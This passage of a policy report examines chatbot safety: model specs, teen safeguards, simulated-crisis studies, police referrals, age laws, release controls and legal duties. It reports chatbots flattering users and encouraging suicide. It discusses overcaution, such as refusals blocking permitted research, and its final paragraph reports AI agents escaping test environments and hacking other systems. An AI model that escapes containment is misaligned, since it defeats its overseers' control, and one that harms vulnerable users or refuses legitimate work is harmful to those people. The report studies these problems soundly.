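OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not reporting adults who might harm themselves. For teenagers, it said it would first try to reach the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and the danger was imminent.

Some safeguards meant to stop users from harming others also offer those users help. In November 2026, OpenAI announced messages that interrupt behaviour linked to child sexual abuse and direct the person to support (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*).

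### Rules on autonomy and danger

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that describes how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the company's Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version has five values, including minimising harm and supporting human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Anthropic published its document, a constitution for Claude, in January 2026.

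The Model Spec allows a model to warn users about choices that mainly affect themselves, but not to override those choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about someone who wants to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret it, but must not treat its own guess about what the user will eventually want "as a decision the user has already made", because that would risk paternalism. Similarly, Mill's officer may warn the traveller about a bridge that is only possibly dangerous, but may not seize him.

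Anthropic's constitution reaches a similar result by having Claude weigh a person's welfare against their autonomy. If an activity is legal and dangerous only to the person who wants to do it, Claude should generally lean towards autonomy. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. Judgement may work better than rules in situations nobody foresaw, but outsiders can check rules more easily because they can point to the reply that broke one.

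OpenAI and Anthropic do not treat suicide as an ordinary personal choice. OpenAI's rules forbid ChatGPT to encourage or enable self-harm. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should direct people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if the business whose app uses Claude has restricted it to another subject. Users can have Claude stop suggesting professional help, but only if the conversation contains no signs of danger. This is soft paternalism, since its premise is that someone in a crisis may not be choosing freely. Extreme dieting is a harder case, because a healthy adult and a person with an eating disorder may ask the same question, and an answer that respects the healthy adult's choice could harm the person with the disorder.

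Both documents are stricter about danger to other people. OpenAI's red lines forbid its models to help with acts such as terrorism, child abuse and the creation of biological or nuclear weapons, and Mowshowitz found them unchanged in October. Anthropic has similar absolute limits. Under the constitution, Claude should handle less extreme requests by imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message. It may have to refuse them all if even one in a million could use the answer to do terrible harm, but it can answer if the possible harm is slight, even when most senders have bad intentions. The user's autonomy counts for much less when other people are in danger, because they have not agreed to the risk.

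An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included among its goals preventing serious harm "to users or others" and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. These goals are usually compatible, but a company that fears lawsuits may prefer its model to refuse even when an answer would have helped the user.

Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, even though OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited that behavior. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases.

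### Protections for teenagers

OpenAI says that under its rules for users under 18, ChatGPT takes extra care with subjects that include self-harm, sexual roleplay, dangerous activities and disordered eating, and with requests for help keeping unsafe behaviour secret. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the rules.

To apply these rules, OpenAI has to know which users are teenagers, but children can lie about their age when they sign up. It therefore uses age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18 from their behaviour and other signals. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the system now keeps checking for new signals and moves users it classifies as teenagers into ChatGPT for Teens. Adults placed there by mistake can prove their age through Persona, an outside company.

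Age prediction can mistake teenagers for adults and adults for teenagers. Suppose that 10 million of a service's 100 million users are teenagers, and that the system correctly identifies 90 per cent of them but also mistakes 5 per cent of adults for teenagers. One million teenagers would then get the adult version, and 4.5 million adults would get the teenage one, where they would make up a third of the users. OpenAI could identify more teenagers by acting on weaker signals, but it would then misplace more adults. Mistakes about adults are easier to correct, because a misplaced adult will notice the restrictions and can appeal, although this requires giving personal details to another company. A teenager with the adult version has little reason to complain.

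In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let a parent and a teenager link their accounts. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off some features. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also notified parents if it bans their child for breaking its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). It is working on a similar alert for temporary suspensions. These safeguards work only if the family has linked the accounts, which a teenager in conflict with their parents may refuse to do. If a parent is abusing the child, an alert about a private conversation could make things worse.

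Self-harm alerts also failed in the Youth AI Safety Institute's October tests, where none reached a parent. That month, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The missing alerts may be the more serious failure, because parents who have set up the controls may watch less closely.

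OpenAI is adding a protection for teenagers that doesn't depend on detecting danger. ChatGPT will stop giving them practical information about weapons and security systems, even if the question looks harmless. A teenager who hides a violent purpose will get no more information than other teenagers, but one who hunts with their family or is curious about how a lock works will also lose a useful answer.

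### Tests with simulated users in crisis

Researchers write fictional users to test how chatbots treat suicidal people without endangering anyone. The largest recent comparison of companion apps with general assistants is MIRROR-Eval, from Singapore's technology and media regulator. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, created six characters, among them a teenage girl and an elderly widow, partly from research on suicides in Singapore. A language model played each character in 20-turn conversations with the public versions of six products. The character had suicidal thoughts but no plan in half of the conversations, and a plan in the other half.

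The researchers tested three Character.AI personas, which brought the total to eight set-ups, and ran 120 conversations with each set-up. Another language model, GPT-5.4, then labelled every reply for seven kinds of protective behaviour and nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as agreeing with hopeless beliefs or drawing the user away from other people. The table gives the share of conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour.

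| System | Type | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | Companion | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | Companion | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | Companion | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | General | 82.5% |
| Replika | Companion | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General | 10.0% |

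The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful instances per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general assistants. Grok accounted for more than half of the general assistants' figure, and the other three averaged fewer than three. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude behaved harmfully at least once in nearly half of their conversations.

Chatbots that detected that a user was suicidal did not always reply safely. Grok detected the danger in 85 per cent of its conversations but usually went on to respond harmfully. The companion apps sometimes replied warmly, but they referred users to crisis help in only 5.4 per cent of conversations, compared with 82.9 per cent for the general assistants. Judging safety by how often a product detects a crisis would therefore make some of these products look much safer than they are.

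The systems also reacted differently once the user had a plan. The share of conversations with five or more harmful instances fell from 23.3 to 10 per cent for GPT-5.5 but rose from 65 to 100 per cent for Grok. In 71 per cent of the companion apps' conversations about a plan, the app glorified suicide, encouraged the user to go further or gave harmful information. The "Therapist" persona did worst on the measure in the table, although its name is the most likely to gain the trust of a person in distress.

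Six outside experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but they did not check GPT-5.4's labels on the conversations. OpenAI makes both GPT-5.4 and one of the best-scoring systems, so the labels could be biased towards that system. Such bias cannot explain why Claude scored even better, and the gap between the companion apps and the safest assistants is too wide to be explained by ordinary labelling errors. The three Character.AI personas are a tiny sample of the tens of millions that users have made, and the researchers chose one of them because it was hostile. The results describe the products as they were between May and July 2026.

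### When the user says no

Many people refuse help the first time someone offers it. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues tested how 17 general-purpose AI models from eight companies respond to such refusals. A simulated user followed a fixed script, disclosing suicidal thoughts, turning down outside help up to ten times, and then changing the subject to medieval history. The researchers ran the script 150 times with each model.

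All 2,550 conversations included a recommendation to seek help, nearly always in the first reply. The models differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after the user refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 of the ten refusals, which means it almost always stopped after the first, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through 9.94. In all five pairs of successive model versions tested, the newer version stopped sooner, and for the two OpenAI pairs the average fell by about half.

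It is not clear, however, that repeating the recommendation more often is better. The Claude models rarely repeated it, but they asked whether the user was safe in nearly every reply while the user was refusing. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating it, but asked about safety in only 0.7 per cent of its replies once the subject had changed. Hardly any model tried to find out why the user was refusing. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, 2 per cent asked what was preventing the user from doing so. The reason matters because someone who is afraid of the bill, or has had a bad experience with a hospital, needs a different answer from someone who is too tired to make a call.

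Models that stopped sooner in recommending outside help were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. This might keep a lonely person talking through the night or persuade them that they need nobody else. No trial has compared the two approaches, and Nepal and colleagues say it is unknown how persistently a model should recommend help.

Claude was the safest system in MIRROR-Eval and among the least persistent here, so a ranking of chatbots depends heavily on what the researchers count. Nepal and colleagues connected to the models directly, without the hidden instructions and extra safety software that consumer apps may add, while Liao's team used the public products. This difference may also help explain why every model in one study recommended help and the companion apps in the other seldom did. A companion app gives a model a persona, which can change how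 the model responds in a crisis.

### Requests about violence

Tests of how chatbots respond to violent requests usually measure whether the chatbot helps. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN published results from tests of ten popular chatbots in which researchers posed as teenage boys planning attacks. Eight of the ten usually gave some practical assistance. Only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence.

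The tests did not measure uplift, since a search engine could have supplied much of the same information. But these requests should have been easy for the safeguards to catch, because the fictional users made their intentions fairly plain. A chatbot that helps such users is unlikely to stop someone more discreet, and even one that refuses them may help an attacker who asks innocent-looking questions one at a time.

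OpenAI's October measures address part of this by restricting information regardless of the user's purpose. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, and will not reconstruct an attack, even from facts available elsewhere online. Users can still ask about the victims, the effects on a community and the warning signs. This will probably remove little capability, because the same facts are easy to find online. A better argument for the restriction is that it might reduce imitation. Teenage suicides rose after television stories about suicide, and an admiring or very detailed conversation about a killer might likewise encourage someone already fascinated by one. This inference relies on evidence about a different kind of death and an older medium, and OpenAI has published no evidence that the restriction works. It said only that the changes would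 start to roll out within weeks.

### Why protection can weaken in long conversations

In August 2025, when Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. A language model bases each reply on its training and the conversation so far. Early replies depend mostly on the training, but after hundreds of messages the conversation contains a strong pattern of tone, roles and agreement, which the model tends to continue. If the conversation exceeds the amount of text the model can process at once, an early mention of suicide may no longer be part of the text it uses to reply.

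Classifiers that check one message at a time have a related weakness, because they can miss a danger that builds up gradually.

Companies have made some progress. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in longer conversations that it had selected for their difficulty. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 per cent of its extended test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56 per cent for Opus 4.1, released four months earlier. Opus 4.5 scored 98.6 per cent on single messages with a clear risk. This gap is consistent with long conversations still being more dangerous, but the two sets of tests were not equally hard, so length alone may not explain it.

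The companies ran these tests themselves, and independent tests are not yet an adequate substitute. Liao and colleagues made their simulated conversations 20 turns long because most of their trial conversations had stopped developing by about the fifteenth. Simulated users evidently run out of things to say much sooner than real ones, since several of the people in the lawsuits talked to a chatbot for months.

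Providers can also look beyond the current message or interrupt the conversation. ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks during long sessions, and it now considers recent chats when deciding how cautious to be about violence. It will also be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Ending the chat removes the pattern the model was following, but it would be a poor remedy for a suicidal user, who might take it as one more rejection.

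### What caution costs

A refusal can hurt the person it is meant to protect. Someone who finally describes their worst thoughts, only to be given a helpline number and refused further discussion, may not try again. Nepal and colleagues cite an argument that safety training can make chatbots less clinically useful by adding crisis resources where they don't belong. For instance, a bereaved person who mentions a brother's suicide may want to talk about him rather than be referred to a crisis line.

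Automatic endings carry the same danger for people with violent thoughts. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often have unwanted images of hurting someone they love. These images horrify them, and they very rarely act on them. They may go over the thoughts repeatedly in search of reassurance, which software could easily mistake for fixation. A pause on their account might seem to confirm their fear that they are dangerous.

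Safeguards also obstruct research. Half of the people using AI in RAND's hacking trial had requests refused, although they were attacking simulated networks with the researchers' permission. Historians, journalists and people who work to prevent shootings will now find ChatGPT less useful for studying past attacks, because the limits apply whatever a user's "age or reason for asking", according to OpenAI (quoted by Constantin). OpenAI therefore doesn't have to judge reasons that it can't verify, but honest researchers can't get the limits lifted by explaining their work unless the company offers a separate programme for verified users.

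Monitoring has drawbacks even when it never leads to a refusal. Software has to scan every conversation to find the few that signal a risk of harm, and employees then read some that turn out to be harmless. People often tell a chatbot things because they think no one else is listening. If they come to expect that someone may read their conversations, some will say less, possibly including those at greatest risk. The provider would then see fewer warning signs and might wrongly conclude that fewer users were in danger.

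### When to tell the police

In 2025, OpenAI's rule was to consider contacting the police when reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else. In February 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it told the Canadian government that it had made the rule more flexible. Reviewers no longer need to find a target, a weapon and a date, all three, before they report someone, because a person planning violence may never mention these to a chatbot. OpenAI said it would have reported the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account under the new rule.

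Suppose, as an invented example, that reviewers see 10,000 worrying accounts in a year, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. A strict threshold for reporting to the police leads to 50 reports and catches four of the ten, while a lower threshold leads to 1,000 reports and catches eight. The lower threshold gives the police a chance to prevent four more attacks, but also has them investigate 946 more people who would not have hurt anyone. Many would accept that trade-off for mass shootings, but it looks much worse for threats to start a fight, so a sensible threshold should depend on how severe the possible harm is as well as how likely.

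Nobody outside OpenAI can say where its rule falls on this scale. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, roughly one for every 4.5 million of its about 900 million weekly users. That rate does not suggest indiscriminate reporting. But Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline, so the figure can't show whether the new rule increased referrals. Bot Mutiny adds that the company gave no breakdown either. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, which would be most useful if it included what the police found and how often they decided that the person was no threat.

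Anthropic has disclosed even less about its rule for reporting users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the company reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so. One involved a user in San Francisco who had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. This puts the company in an awkward position, and a public rule would help show that it treats threats against other people the same way.

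A mistaken report to the police can do serious harm. The user may have been writing a thriller, or someone else may have been using the account. Officers who arrive expecting a gunman may find a confused and frightened person, and such encounters sometimes end in injury or death. The police also receive a record of private conversations that they had no other grounds to see. In less urgent cases, a provider could contact a mental health crisis team instead, but it would have to find one near the user that accepts reports from a company about someone it has never met.

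## Limits on access and duties set by law

Companies largely choose their own safeguards and can weaken them when competition increases. A law can set a minimum for every provider, and either laws or companies can bar some people from using a system at all. Most legal rules on chatbots took effect in 2026 or will take effect in 2027. There is good evidence of what these rules require, some evidence of how companies have responded, and almost none of whether fewer people are harmed.

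### The misuse–use trade-off

Nearly every access limit blocks some legitimate users as well as harmful ones. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, compare the two effects by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit of legitimate use. The targetedness ratio measures how much more the restriction reduces misuse than legitimate use. It depends on how often the restriction affects each kind of use and how much harm or benefit it removes when it does.

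Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm a restriction prevents for each unit of benefit it removes. A result above 1 favours the restriction, before counting the cost of running it.

Anderljung and Hazell use software that predicts toxins as their example of a narrow target for restrictions. In 2021 two researchers showed that a drug-discovery program could propose poisons instead of medicines. It listed more than 40,000 within hours. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such programs only online, blocking results above a toxicity threshold, approving researchers who need them, and keeping a log. Spear phishing, in which scammers tailor emails to the recipient, is a much broader target. A scam email can look just like a marketing email, so a model that refused to write anything similar would refuse many honest people.

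With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| | Toxicity filter | Refusing persuasive personal emails |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of all legitimate use | $10 million | $10 million |
| Harm from all misuse | $5 million | $1 million |
| Value ratio | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Misuses caught | 90% | 60% |
| Legitimate uses caught by mistake | 1% | 20% |
| Harm removed from each misuse caught | 100% | 50% |
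| Benefit lost from each legitimate use caught | 20% | 100% |
| Targetedness ratio | 450 | 1.5 |
| Harm prevented per $1 of benefit lost | $225 | $0.15 |

Toxicologists lose only a fifth of the benefit because they can apply for approval. Half the harm from the blocked scams still occurs because scammers switch to another tool. The email rule does more harm than it prevents, even though it is three times as likely to block a scam as an honest message, because the total value of honest use is so much greater.

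Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act after someone has used a model's output, when the police or a platform can see what they did with it. They would restrict a capability when later action is not effective enough, the possible harm is very large and the restriction is well targeted. They also point out that academics who lose access to a model can't examine it for faults.

The test covers only intentional harm, so it is poorly suited to harm to the user. The same conversation may be both dangerous and helpful to a suicidal teenager. Judging an age limit therefore requires weighing the harm it prevents against the help it withholds from the children it excludes.

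### Age limits

Barring children from all chatbots would affect most children. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbot use is more common among children than among adults, about two-thirds of whom use them. Governments have mostly restricted particular products or features instead of imposing such a ban.

Since 9 March 2026, Australia has required companion chatbots that can produce sexually explicit, highly violent or self-harm material to confirm that users are at least 18 before giving them access to it. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* puts the maximum penalty for defying a direction to comply at A$49.5 million. Adults can still see the material, but they may have to prove their age.

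Australia also has the best evidence that regulatory pressure changes what companies offer. In October 2025 its online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to four companion services, none of which had meaningful age checks. eSafety reports that Character.AI then introduced checks for Australians and removed chat for under-18s, while Chub AI withdrew from the country. Chai began charging for access, which is a weaker response because a paywall doesn't establish a user's age. These changes don't show whether the children stopped using companions, moved to another app or felt better.

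On 25 November 2026 Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services, including chatbots, to reduce foreseeable harm before it happens. The duties include annual risk assessments, according to Smalley's *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (2026). ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue. The opposition leader called the law a "blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that the lower house amended the bill's definition of harm to children to include chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence, but did not ban children from using chatbots.

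In the United States, the states set the rules. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, report that companion chatbot laws are already in effect in New York, California and Hawaii, with nine more states to follow in 2027. Most of the twelve laws give minors extra protection only if the provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to ask users their age.

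California's Adam's Law, signed on 10 September 2026, requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. A phone's operating system will tell an app which age bracket the user belongs to, based on the age recorded when the account was set up (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). For people who use a web browser, companies will need another method, such as estimating age from a face or checking an identity document. Under draft regulations, a user's own word would not count as proof. Most of the duties begin on 1 July 2027.

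In October, New York adopted a law that, from 1 January 2027, bars companies from offering twelve categories of chatbot feature to minors or to anyone whose age they have not checked. Each violation can cost up to $25,000. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the law applies to far more than products sold as companions. The categories include encouragement of self-harm, simulated emotional relationships and "flattery or sycophancy". Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, asks where ordinary encouragement turns into illegal flattery, and the answer will matter to any company that builds a homework tutor.

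The flattery rule addresses a behaviour that appears in many accounts of delusion, but it protects only minors. It leaves out adults like Stein-Erik Soelberg and Jonathan Gavalas, because chatbots can still flatter any adult who passes the age check.

Congress has not agreed on a national rule. The House passed a package of child safety bills in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless" and that a Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, some covering chatbots.

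The UK government has announced plans to keep under-18s away from chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content and to stop other chatbots from offering children sexual role-play. MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026) reports that chatbots will also have to make under-18s take breaks. These plans are separate from the ban on social media for under-16s, which ministers expect to enforce from 26 May 2027.

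In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, prohibits systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 that would require a guardian's consent before a child could use AI for emotional companionship. The rules would also require a human to take over a conversation when a user talks explicitly about suicide. This would be a much stronger duty than showing a helpline number, and it would be expensive for a service with millions of users.

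School districts have imposed the most straightforward bans. In September 2026, New York City barred elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* These bans may protect learning, but they can do little for a teenager in distress, who is likely to be at home with a phone.

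#### Whether age limits cover the right products

Many of these rules single out companions, but most children who talk to AI use a general assistant. eSafety reports that 79 per cent of the 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in an Australian survey had used an assistant or a companion, but only 8 per cent had used a companion. McStay (2026) objects that Britain is regulating romantic AI while teenagers overwhelmingly confide in ChatGPT. A limit on romantic companions might have kept Sewell Setzer away from the character he was attached to, but it would not have applied to Adam Raine, who used a homework tool.

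Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues, in *Young people have bigger worries about AI*, call the British limit reasonable but say that it addresses only a small part of the risk. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* reaches a similar view. It finds documented harm among adults as well as minors, limited scientific evidence on minors, and no meaningful policy distinction between companions and other chatbots. Rules about features, like New York's, avoid the need to sort products, but they require companies and courts to decide what counts as each feature.

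Age checks mostly burden adults. In Britain, checking every chatbot user would mean asking well over 30 million adults for evidence of their age in order to identify the children. People who value privacy most, perhaps because they want to discuss an illness or an abusive partner, may stay away. New York tries to limit this burden. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies there must offer a method that doesn't rely on a government document and must delete the age data afterwards. Britain's privacy regulator reviewed 14 age-checking companies and concluded that checks need not threaten privacy, according to Smalley (2026) in *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media*. The review shows that a careful company can protect users' privacy, but not that every company will.

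Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that lawmakers are copying age verification and blanket bans that failed on social media, and recommends parental controls and targeted safeguards. Parental controls have the gaps described earlier, but cutting off a child who has told only a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is also risky. No trial has tested whether such children do better with a restricted chatbot or with none.

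### Staged release and verified users

Companies have experimented with limiting who may use a model since 2019, when OpenAI developed GPT-2, an early text generator. OpenAI feared that people would use it for disinformation and spam, so it published only a small version in February and released larger ones in stages. It released the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers nine months to study a modest threat, but by the end of it graduate students had built and published a similar model, which showed how quickly others could catch up.

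In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and required people to apply for access. It dropped the waiting list the next year. The same two methods, delaying access and requiring an application, are now used for far more capable models.

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, gave Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen large technology and finance companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. The aim was to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had a comparable model. Members found 10,000 or more vulnerabilities, which is the strongest evidence that a restricted release can do some good, though that count doesn't measure how many attacks the project prevented. A small hospital outside the project could benefit only indirectly, when its suppliers fixed their products and the hospital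 installed the fixes.

Other programmes approve users individually. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, introduced in February 2026, offers security professionals fewer refusals if they verify their identity. OpenAI has also offered vetted life-science organisations a less restricted model, and Anthropic can exempt approved customers from its biology filters. This kind of approval keeps the loss to legitimate users low for the toxicity filter in the table above.

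Verification works best against outsiders with no plausible reason for their request. It is much weaker against trusted insiders, such as the suspected sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, who would probably have passed a check of professional credentials. Attackers can also get around verification by using stolen accounts, and the NCSC found that some already buy access to closed models from illegal resellers. Providers therefore still need to monitor what verified users do.

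Independent researchers, students and people in countries with poor identity records are the most likely to fail verification wrongly. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that a provider could deny access to fewer legitimate users by judging behaviour over many requests instead of relying on a single one, which would also give less protection to an attacker with good credentials.

None of this does anything for a user in crisis. Nobody should have to verify their identity before a chatbot will treat them safely.

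### Government control over release

Until 2026, American companies decided for themselves when to release a model. A June 2026 executive order then called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now face a licensing system in practice.

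The policy is meant to prevent large-scale harm to other people, such as attacks on infrastructure. Outsiders can't tell whether it has done so. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Thirty days is also short compared with the four to seven months by which open-weight models have recently trailed in cyberattack skill. The month adds usefully to the adaptation buffer if officials use it to warn the owners of vulnerable systems, but defenders gain little if officials use it only to decide whether to approve the model.

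The withdrawal of Anthropic's models lasted 19 days and affected every customer, including those using the models to write software or find weaknesses in it. This is about as untargeted as a restriction can be, so under the misuse–use test only a very large expected harm could justify it. The government may have had evidence of such a harm. But Kapoor and Narayanan warned against interventions that bypass normal lawmaking. When officials act in secret, nobody can check whether they removed a model for safety or for some other reason.

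Congress could give the power a firmer legal basis. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The bill would also override state AI laws, so it could strengthen control over frontier models while removing some state protections for chatbot users.

### Why these limits stop at open-weight models

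Age checks, applications for access and account bans need a provider who can enforce them each time a person uses the model, and a downloaded model runs without one. A person who downloads the model can also disable its safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell note that this took only a trivial change in early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a government can fine the developer or order it to stop distributing them, but neither step removes the copies people have already downloaded. Export controls have the same weakness. A US rule from January 2025 covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights, since requiring an export license would achieve little when anyone abroad can already download the file. The government abandoned the rule that May.

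The law can still apply to people who use downloaded weights. A company that builds a companion app on an open model has the same duties in California as one that trained its own model. Britain's new offence of possessing a program that makes child abuse images also applies to individuals with downloaded models. But enforcement depends on the police learning about the offender some other way, as with other private crimes.

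Developers have more options before release. They can test the model, hold it back or give defenders early access. They can also remove dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of the data for small language models. This hardly changed the models' general abilities, and the models resisted substantial later training meant to restore the missing knowledge. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the conversation, so filtering protects best against people who don't know where to find that information.

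Filtering training data can also make a product worse. When Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, users complained that the new version drew people badly, and many kept using the old one. The company loosened the filter within weeks. A narrow field such as virology is a better candidate for filtering, because few users would notice the missing knowledge.

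All of these steps depend on the developer's cooperation or on a government with power over the developer. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and California and EU laws have limited influence over what those companies publish in China. If one developer releases a capable model without precautions, all the other developers' precautions lose much of their value.

### Legal duties on chatbot providers

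A law can leave access open and tell the provider what it owes its users or the public. The main laws stood as follows in December 2026:

| Law | Status | Main duties | Harm addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI; suicide and self-harm protocol | User |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | In effect from 1 January 2027, mostly from 1 July | Age checks, risk assessments, audits | Child users |
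| New York companion law | In force | Disclosure; suicide and self-harm protocol | User |
| New York S9051B | In effect from 1 January 2027 | No unsafe features for minors or unchecked users | Child users |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | Catastrophic harm to others |
| New York RAISE Act | In effect from 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Catastrophic harm to others |
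| Illinois SB 315 | In effect from the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits | Catastrophic harm to others |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Mainly large-scale harm |

All twelve state companion laws require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to help. Tobey and colleagues write that Oregon's goes further than most because it tells companies to use clinical expertise in deciding how to respond when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. The law doesn't define good practice, but it requires companies to work it out. Nepal and colleagues found that general models differ most in how they respond after a referral when the suicidal thoughts continue.

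California's SB 243 had been in force for at least four months when Liao's team found that companion apps rarely referred simulated users to crisis help. This suggests that the law had not led companies to improve their products everywhere, but it doesn't prove that they broke the law, because the team works in Singapore and a company may treat Californians differently. Better evidence should come from July 2027, when companies must begin reporting each year how many crisis referrals they make. The law also allows anyone harmed by a violation to sue for at least $1,000, so families can avoid some of the disputes about causation in the larger lawsuits.

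A referral protocol costs a company little, but it can encourage the company to show a helpline number and end the conversation. When a child faces a credible and imminent threat, Adam's Law goes further and requires the company either to notify a linked parent or to give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Because the company may choose, it doesn't have to alert a parent who might be contributing to the danger.

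The laws on frontier models concern much larger disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, or to a billion dollars in damage, so a hundred separate suicides would not count. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can bring a fine of $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine matters less to a company of that size than the publicity does.

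These laws mostly require companies to write down what they will do and report when something goes wrong. The immediate benefit is information, since even a thorough framework may not work in practice. To address this, Illinois became the first state to require annual outside audits, as Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). No audit will take place before 2028, and the models will have changed several times by then.

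The EU has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over AI agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think a research exemption covers that testing. The outcome will show how much the EU's AI Act can do about dangers that arise before a product is released.

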